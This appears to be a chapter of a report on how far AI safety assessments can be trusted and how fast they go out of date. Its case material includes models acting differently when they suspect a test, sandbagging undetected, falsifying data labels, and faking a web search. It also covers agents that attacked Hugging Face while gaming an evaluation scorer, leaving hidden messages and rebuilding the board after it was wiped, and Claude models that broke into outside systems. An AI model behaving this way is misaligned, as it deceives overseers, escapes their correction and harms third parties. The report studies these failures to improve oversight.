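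Astra, by contrast, behaved well in Apollo's tests. Apollo tested a near-final version for three days, with fast access and a view of the model's reasoning on two of them, in six environments designed to elicit deception or sabotage. In one environment, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo did not claim that Astra was hiding anything, but concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

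Some arithmetic shows why the spoken awareness is not the whole difficulty. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, that it suspects one in a share a of runs, and that it misbehaves at rate p in the others. Then:

observed rate = (1 − a) × p, so p = observed rate / (1 − a)

If Astra suspected a test in 50.6% of runs, the true rate would be 0.34%, compared with the observed 0.17%. If it suspected a test in 99% of runs but usually didn't mention it, the true rate would be 17%. An assessor who reads the model's reasoning learns how often it mentions a test, which may be much less often than it suspects one. Discarding the runs in which it mentions a test doesn't solve this, and may remove the most revealing runs, because a scenario that offers an obvious opportunity for sabotage tends to look like a test.

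### Transluce's study of apparent identity

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Transluce, August 2026) shows how a model can adapt to its circumstances without saying so. The researchers presented Claude models with 280 user identities through details such as an email address and a short memory file: 70 well-known AI figures, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The models predicted their own choices in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. The questions were the same for every identity, with about 100 for each task.

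The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems, than with ordinary users. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Its rate of outright refusals did not change. Some individuals had a larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own choices fell by 5.0 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. The invented AI employees shifted Claude's answers in the same direction as the well-known figures, but by less. An evaluator who logs in with a work address could therefore slightly change the results.

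The team then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Among the older models, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, but their behaviour still shifted. Someone monitoring the older models' reasoning would have seen a warning that is now mostly absent, though Gemini 3.5 Flash still mentioned the user 63% of the time. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

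These shifts are too small to discredit a safety test, and most of the tasks measured what a model said about itself rather than what it did. The researchers could see only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, so they may have missed some mentions. The study's more worrying implication is that many alignment tests, because they use invented names and companies, would miss any behaviour that a model reserves for real and important people.

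### Testing on real conversations

Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors must not rely on artificial tests alone, but also observe the model when it has no indication that it is being watched. The most direct way to do this is to examine real conversations after release, but by then users have already encountered the failures. OpenAI has tried to get similar evidence before release by replaying old conversations with a new model.

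In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the team used the resulting rates to predict how often each kind would occur after release. To check these predictions, the same grader later examined real conversations with the released model. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

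The replayed conversations looked much less like tests than conventional evaluations did. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conversations in every group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

Replay's predictions were useful but uneven. For behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, which is close to chance. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours,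 and its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially. Developers most need to know about those behaviours, but nobody can tell in advance which they will be.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that differences in configuration can cause larger errors than an out-of-date sample of conversations.

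The same grader produced both the predictions and the later rates, so misbehaviour it can't detect would be missing from both. The conversations also excluded business customers, coding agents and anything with an attached file, so they would not cover most of what the bank wants from Plover.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its actions depend on files and services that have since changed, and rerunning it live could do real damage. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original records and code, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

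OpenAI used this method on 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing Astra. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the flags are independent, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. But the true gap may be smaller, because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught only about half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the two models' true rates would be nearly the same. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Replay may become less convincing as models improve.

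Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would behave better. Their predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a chatbot, but the team did not test this approach on agents.

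Steinhardt doubts the value of examining random interactions because this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Replaying old conversations with a new model partly answers this objection. OpenAI's team first saw calculator hacking with GPT-5.1, and a later audit of a simulated release showed that replay would have revealed the behaviour in advance. But calculator hacking was fairly common, whereas a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Old conversations also contain only what people asked of older models. If Plover gains the ability to move money in June, conversations from May won't show how it handles a payment.

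Chiodo is right about the failures that cause most everyday trouble, because samples of real use, unlike artificial tests, measure how common those failures are. But Steinhardt's objection is decisive for rare and severe failures. Assessors have to build the situations that might cause these failures, and such situations are the most likely to make a model suspect a test. AISI built its test of Astra from earlier incidents and recommends this approach, but it calls spotting failures that no previous model has shown an "urgent and open technical question".

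### What a suspicious model's results still show

A model that succeeds in a capability test has shown it has the skill, even if it suspected it was being tested. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately built route for an attacker. AISI had expected no model released that year to beat it, but GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

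Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the model's safeguards were off, no human defenders responded, and a misconfigured router gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer using the public version could do the same to a real company with a competent security team.

Failure is harder to interpret when a model has identified a task as a likely test, because it may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without alerting monitors built to catch this, at least when researchers told it to. This doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag. A low score from a model that can sandbag undetected is still evidence that it lacks the ability being tested, but weaker evidence than the same score from a model that can't.

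Misbehaviour in a test shows that the model will misbehave in at least some circumstances, which gives the developer something to fix. But if the model thought its actions had no consequences, how often it would misbehave in real use remains uncertain. If a model behaves well but suspects it is being tested, the result supports only the conclusion that it behaves well when it thinks someone may be watching. That is useful to a bank that checks every action its AI agent takes and makes sure the agent can tell, but much less useful to one that leaves the agent unsupervised overnight.

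Evidence about a model's goals can make good behaviour in tests more reassuring. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. If he is right, a model that behaves well in a test is unlikely to be doing so to serve such a goal, though it may still cut corners when its work seems unlikely to be checked.

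A newer model can score better than an older one just because it recognises more tests. OpenAI checked for this in its replay of coding tasks by dropping every task on which either model mentioned being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Stated suspicions of being tested therefore probably don't explain the improvement, but the check could not remove tasks on which Astra suspected a test without mentioning it.

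## How quickly does a finding go out of date?

An accurate finding can become misleading when something it depended on changes, such as the model, the software around it, the people who use or attack it, or the developer's policies and staff. Software can change within hours, while a policy may stay in place for years before the developer drops it in a day. Most changes leave some findings intact, so a reader needs to know what changed as well as when.

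### The model

Developers often change a model without changing its name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year, about one every ten weeks. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

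OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Although the model was called GPT-4o throughout, a finding from early April that it didn't unduly flatter its users would have been accurate on the 23rd, misleading by the 25th, and accurate again by the end of the 29th.

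OpenAI admits that it did not announce the update in advance and that its release notes contained too little information. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so a fault lasting only a few days could still reach a very large number of people.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Repeating the usual tests after an update can therefore show that a finding is out of date only if those tests measure what has changed.

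An update to a model's personality mainly casts doubt on findings about its behaviour, such as how honest it is or what it refuses to do. A finding that the model has too little knowledge of biology to help build a weapon would probably still hold. Training a much more capable model casts doubt on both kinds of finding.

A model can change while assessors are still testing it. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected the results in its report after this warning, except those it attributes to an early checkpoint. It sent OpenAI a preliminary draft on 14 November.

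### Prompts, tools and safeguards

In July 2025 xAI changed the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and within hours Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update made late on 7 July to code upstream of the chatbot. The update had reactivated old instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause and that the update had been active for 16 hours.

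The new prompt would have made an early July test of the Grok chatbot on X outdated overnight, though a test of the underlying language model could have remained accurate. There was no obvious reason for findings about Grok's mathematical or coding ability to change. To tell which findings a new prompt could make outdated, an assessor therefore has to know which ones came from tests that used the old prompt.

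New tools can matter more than new instructions. The assessors found that Plover never moved money without permission, but it had no way of moving money when they tested it. Once the bank connects Plover to its payment system, that finding is still true but no longer reassuring. Safeguards can also lapse unintentionally, as Anthropic's classifiers did for eleven months.

### Users and attackers

A model can become riskier without any change to the model or its software if people start using it differently. When OpenAI explained the sycophancy problem, it wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone writing a birthday poem. An assessment made soon after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 could have measured the model's flattery correctly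 and still underestimated the harm that flattery would do in 2025.

Habits of this kind change over months, but the amount of use can grow faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used AI worth $2,400 a day at public prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000, an increase of 105%. If spending is proportional to the number of tasks and the share that go wrong stays the same, the median researcher's agents caused 62% more incidents in October than in September. September's count of incidents would then be much too low for October, even though a finding about the rate of misbehaviour per task would still be correct.

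Findings about safeguards go out of date particularly quickly because attackers look for ways around the safeguards. A filter may resist attack for months and then fail on the day someone publishes a way past it. The bypass doesn't affect findings about what the model can do, but it makes them more important because more people can then use those abilities.

### Policies and staff

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a pledge to pause training more powerful models if the company's safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

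Earlier assessments had given Anthropic credit for the pledge, which lasted 29 months. Dropping it did not affect test results for any Claude model, but it undermined the conclusion that Anthropic would stop if a future model became too dangerous. That conclusion was the main reason for an assessor to care about the pledge. The old finding is now wrong even if Anthropic had good reason to drop the pledge.

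Changes inside a company can also make an unfavourable finding obsolete. According to OpenAI, its researchers' documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other work. Growth picked up after the Hugging Face attack in July. Anyone relying on a January finding that the team was small would have underestimated it by autumn. But the transferred researchers can move back, and time spent is weak evidence of what they achieved.

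### Does anyone know the rate of decay?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues warned that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They give sensible reasons for this judgement but no figures for how many findings fail in a given time.

The GPT-4o and Grok cases show that a finding can go out of date within days or even hours. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because developers publish long explanations of updates that went badly but rarely publish them for updates that left every earlier finding intact.

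Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, are more specific about which findings age fastest. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, and the paper compares three things they could examine:

- Assurance about the model decays fastest, because jailbreaks, prompting strategies and model designs keep changing.
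- Assurance about surrounding systems, such as logging and access controls, decays at a medium rate.
- Assurance about governance, such as who can stop a release, decays slowly because companies seldom change these arrangements.

These ratings are also judgements, since Gomez and colleagues give a reason for each but no observed rate of decay. The ranking plausibly describes how often things change, but the pause pledge shows that a stable arrangement can end abruptly. A bank might reasonably recheck Northfield's rules less often than Plover's behaviour, but it shouldn't assume that a rule will weaken gradually enough for someone to notice.

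Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. METR and Redwood published their findings about OpenAI's monitoring system 93 days after the date the findings applied to. If a developer released a model exactly every 110 days, a report with that delay would have about an 85% chance (93/110) of appearing after the developer had released a newer model.

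### A fixed model and a company that keeps training

METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report concerned the models that existed on 15 July. Models that Anthropic trains later can't make the review's conclusion false. New evidence could make it false, since someone may discover that the July models were more capable than METR thought, but the models do not improve on their own. If the bank could keep the March version of Plover with the same tools and permissions, the March findings would still go out of date, but mainly because of new users, new attacks and better ways of bringing out what Plover can do.

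A finding about a company describes something that keeps changing. Most people who read that Anthropic's models pose little risk will assume this means its current models. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had trained newer ones. The Indian Express reported that staff using the most capable internal model claimed twice the productivity gains they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such self-reports are unreliable, but they suggest that an estimate of AI's usefulness to the company could quickly become too low.

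METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to address this problem. The report assesses companies rather than a particular model, and METR intends to repeat it periodically instead of waiting for a model release. For the first one, between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down.

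METR itself suggested that the reassuring half of that conclusion would not hold for long, because it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. It tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026.

Findings about a company's practices can last longer than findings about one version of its system. Suppose assessors establish that Northfield tests every new version of Plover before giving it to customers and withdraws any version that fails. That finding would still be useful after the June update, when the results for the March version no longer applied. Its usefulness would depend on Northfield keeping up the practice and on the tests being good enough. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that a company can test every update and still miss a serious fault.

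### Calculating when a safety argument expires

Some safety arguments depend on a model being unable to do long tasks on its own. For these, the time horizon gives a rough way of estimating when the argument will fail. If the argument holds until the horizon has grown by a factor of k, and the horizon doubles every D days, then:

time left = D × log₂ k

If the argument fails once the horizon has grown fourfold, two doublings remain. How long they take depends on which estimate of the doubling time one uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. AISI estimates 4.2 months, but for the horizon at 80% success rather than 50%.

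The last column of the table assumes that the report appears 93 days after its as-of date, as the report on OpenAI's monitoring system did.

| Doubling time | Time from the as-of date to fourfold growth | Time left on publication |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 178 days, or about 6 months | 85 days, or about 3 months |
| Four months (Anthropic) | About 8 months | About 5 months |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 392 days, or about 13 months | 299 days, or about 10 months |

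*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the same METR update, gives the fastest rate, with recent growth of about tenfold a year. This implies a doubling every 110 days and fourfold growth in a little over seven months. At that rate, more than half of the argument's useful life is over before anyone outside can read it.

Uncertainty about the starting point can matter more than the choice of growth rate. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If an argument fails at 48 hours, the 12-hour estimate leaves two doublings before that point. With a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon would take about nine months to reach 48 hours from the bottom of the interval, but at the top it would already have passed it.

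### METR's six-month forecast

METR attached a time limit of this kind to its findings about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It estimated that the model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. It then resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates, and projected the horizon forward from each. It moved the starting point back by 60 days in case OpenAI had already been using a similarly capable model internally. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

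METR thought most ways of doing the calculation would give an upper limit below 20 hours. It judged that even models at that level were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to sustain themselves outside human control. METR therefore concluded that the risk from OpenAI's models would remain very low for six months if the trend held.

For GPT-5, METR had instead set the limit as an amount of improvement, equal to the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR now thinks such limits should refer to time or computing power, to avoid circularity. Readers would have to test a new model to learn whether it had exceeded the permitted improvement, and the old finding was supposed to save them that work. They can check whether six months have passed without testing anything. But a date stays the same if progress speeds up, so METR also had to assume that nothing would break the trend.

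Someone also has to replace the finding when it expires. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation reports on o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out at intervals of 113 and 104 days. The next report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out 219 days later, on 26 June 2026, more than a month after the six months had ended. METR's company-wide exercise in February and March filled part of the gap.

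### Limits of extrapolation

Forecasts based on these trends can go wrong quickly. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case progress was speeding up. Fifty days later, after METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, since METR had few tasks of that length and had often guessed how long they would take a person.

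If the forum post is right, an expiry date based on the 89-day rate would instead come too early. The post argues that recent gains came from rapidly increasing the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' total computing power, it can no longer grow so much faster than the total, and progress should return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

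METR's study of Anthropic found benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. At that rate, a finding that would have lasted a year at the old pace would last a little over six months, or about four to eight months across the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This assumes that the finding depends on the abilities the benchmarks measure. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, in a post carried by ETV Bharat, that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

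Benchmarks may also be the wrong guide to when a model becomes dangerous in practice. Naam thinks that AI does much worse on real research than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. He argues that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon, the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's figures support his view that the horizon is short more clearly than his view that it is growing slowly. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight.

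On METR's curve with b equal to 1, these changes imply that the 50% horizon grew by factors of about 2.9 and 3.6 in seven months. It therefore doubled every four or five months, close to the rate that Anthropic and AISI give for METR's tasks. But the horizon was only about three hours, so an argument that fails at 48 hours of real research work would hold until the horizon had doubled four more times, which would take more than 15 months at this rate. These figures are rough because OpenAI's researchers may have given their agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

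An assessor should therefore choose a measure that matches the danger. For an argument about research that depends on sustained, reliable work, OpenAI's internal figures may be the better guide, and the benchmark date will tend to be conservative. For an attack that a model can retry until it succeeds, the benchmark date is safer. It would be reckless to choose the slower rate just because it keeps the report useful for longer.

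### Risk before release

Developers usually arrange outside tests around a model's release, but a powerful model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares testing around release with crash tests for cars, which make sense because a car mainly endangers people once it is on the road. Before an AI model is released, someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Tests just before release come too late to prevent this during training or internal use.

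Theft is a particularly persistent risk because someone can steal a model even when nobody is running it. A company therefore can't remove the risk by stopping its staff from using the model and withdrawing it from the public. A finding that the company has strong security has to remain true for as long as the company keeps the model.

METR made this argument in January 2025. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, as writing that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a capable, misaligned model to cause harm during training or internal tests.

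METR recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities at least before they let their staff use a model widely, and that they try to forecast those abilities before training. It still considers testing before release necessary to prevent harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime. One difficulty with earlier testing is that developers may produce new versions faster than auditors can examine them. Gomez and colleagues think audits of such models may be infeasible.

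Hobbhahn's claim is convincing for sabotage and escape, but not for every kind of harm. GPT-4o's sycophancy could do little damage until OpenAI released the update publicly, so a better test just before release would have come in time. But a pre-release test can't show that a model did nothing harmful during the months when only the developer's staff were using it. If the developer never releases the model, there may be no outside test at all.

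## How have past assessments compared with what happened later?

To compare an assessment with later events, a reader needs to know what the assessors claimed, what date the claim applied to, what happened afterwards, and whether the claim covered events of that kind. For example, if Plover deleted a customer's database in May, that would count against the March finding only if the customer was still running the March version and Plover did not have permission to delete the database.

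People usually look back at an assessment because something went wrong, and cases chosen for that reason can't show how often assessments fail. Suppose a journalist finds five reassuring reports that came out shortly before a disaster. Those five would be half of all reassuring reports if assessors wrote ten in that period, but only 1% if they wrote 500. METR's list of publications includes ten pieces of work on particular companies' models, reports or monitoring between October 2025 and November 2026. Calculating an error rate for METR would require following up all ten, including those that no later incident has drawn attention to.

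### METR's June summary and the attack on Hugging Face

METR published its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. It had been unable to measure the model's time horizon reliably, but it did not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR had focused on Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment because it thought capability was, for now, the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control. Fifteen days later, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

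OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model, similar in scale to Sol, that OpenAI used only internally. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 95% of the 700 agents that joined the attack ran on this model and about 5%, or roughly 35, ran on Sol. Sol's part was still serious, since its agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had at first called the other model "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) explained that it was a research prototype never intended for release.

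The attack on Hugging Face did not contradict METR's conclusion about automated research, because it was not an example of automated AI research. The model behind most of the attack was also not the one METR had assessed.

Later events gave less support to a broader remark in the summary, where METR took OpenAI's disclosure of Sol's misbehaviour as a sign that the company would also notice more serious problems, such as systematic power-seeking. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents began leaving unauthorised messages for one another on a shared internal server on 12 May, 45 days before METR published. They reached the internet on 26 May. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, three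 days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

It is debatable whether METR's remark covers these events. METR had credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal deployments, whereas the July agents were in an evaluation. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents were mainly trying to fool the evaluation's automatic scorer, which falls short of seeking power. But a reader of METR's remark would reasonably have expected OpenAI to notice within days that about 1,200 agents were coordinating on its own servers. The remark was already too generous when METR made it, because the messages had started in May.

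The most useful warning in the summary was Sol's unusually high rate of cheating. Another model led the attack, but OpenAI later identified agents' attempts to cheat as one of the main causes of the attack. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR had discussed the cheating largely as an obstacle to measuring Sol's time horizon, so a reader looking for a verdict could easily have missed the warning.

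After its company-wide exercise in February and March, METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to find and shut down in the coming months. This came closer to anticipating what happened in July, when agents rebuilt their message board within days of OpenAI wiping it, although OpenAI began stopping their evaluation runs on the day of the alert. The forecast matches these events only loosely, because METR was concerned with agents running without human knowledge or permission, and OpenAI had started these agents itself.

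The earlier work also did not prepare specialists for what happened. One of the three outside investigators, who studies dangerous AI behaviour professionally, wrote an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and called the attack "a major warning shot". Ordinary readers of METR's reports could therefore hardly have expected it.

### Anthropic's risk rating before and after July

Anthropic rates the risk that misalignment in its models will lead to a catastrophe. It raised this rating after its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The table draws on Anthropic (2026) for Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no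 plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| June | System card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low" in the summary, corrected on 25 June to "very low" |
| 24 July | System card for Opus 5 | "Very low" |
| August | Risk report, applying as of 15 July | "Low" |
| 1 September | System card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | "Low" |

The three incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic's instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had reached a real company. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but persuaded itself otherwise. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions about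 progress from three uncontrolled cases.

These incidents weakened Anthropic's argument for rating Opus 5's risk "very low", but they do not show that the rating was wrong. Anthropic had argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning traits, and that Fable 5's risk was very low. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards. However, Anthropic did not name Opus 5 among the models involved in the incidents. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic also restricts this part of its risk report to the most catastrophic outcomes, and break-ins at three organisations are not on that scale. Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, the date on the Opus 5 card, so the rating probably took no account of them.

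Anthropic said it raised the rating between July and August because it had become less certain how dangerous its models were, so the rise does not show that the models had become more dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's statement that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The August report applied to an earlier date than the Opus 5 card. It also covered an internal model that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, so the two ratings did not cover the same models.

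A correction in June changed the rating in the Mythos 5 card's summary from "low" to "very low", the rating already given in the card's detailed section. Someone tracking the ratings from a saved copy of the original card would see "low" in June, "very low" in July and "low" again in August, and could mistakenly conclude that the risk had briefly fallen.

A further difficulty is that the ratings have no numbers attached. Suppose that "very low" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and "low" meant 1%. The probability of a year without a catastrophe would be 99.9% in one case and 99% in the other, so an uneventful year would hardly favour either rating. For the evidence to favour "very low" by 20 to 1, the number of uneventful years would have to be:

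n = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 331

Thezvi's review *Claude Opus 4.8* similarly argues, without the arithmetic, that the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that the risk isn't rising. Observers can therefore test Anthropic's rating only indirectly, by tracking smaller events that should be rare if the rating is right.

Those smaller events are easy to miss. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 evaluation runs. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, led to unauthorised access. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The lack of any reported break-in from April to July was therefore weak evidence that none had happened.

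### Audits and inspections in other fields

In fields with thousands of similar organisations, researchers can calculate error rates by following up the clean reports as well as the bad ones. Financial auditors must add a "going-concern" warning to their report if they have substantial doubt that a company can stay in business, usually for another year in the United States. Carson, Fargher and colleagues (2013) reviewed research on these warnings in *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty*. They found that roughly half of the American public companies that went bankrupt had received no such warning in their last audit report. Typically, 80% to 90% of the companies that did receive one did not go bankrupt in the following year.

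Auditors' warnings can be very informative even when they miss half of all bankruptcies and most of the companies warned about survive. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 companies go bankrupt in a year, auditors warned about 50 of them, and 15% of all companies with warnings go bankrupt. Auditors would then have issued about 333 warnings. Of the other 9,667 companies, 50 go bankrupt, or about 0.5%. A company with a warning is therefore about 29 times as likely to go bankrupt as one without.

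Some apparent false alarms may also be successes, because a warning can push managers to raise money or cut costs. A warning can also make failure more likely by frightening lenders away. The same problem would arise with AI. If assessors report a flaw in Plover and Northfield prevents harm by fixing it, the report could later look needlessly alarming.

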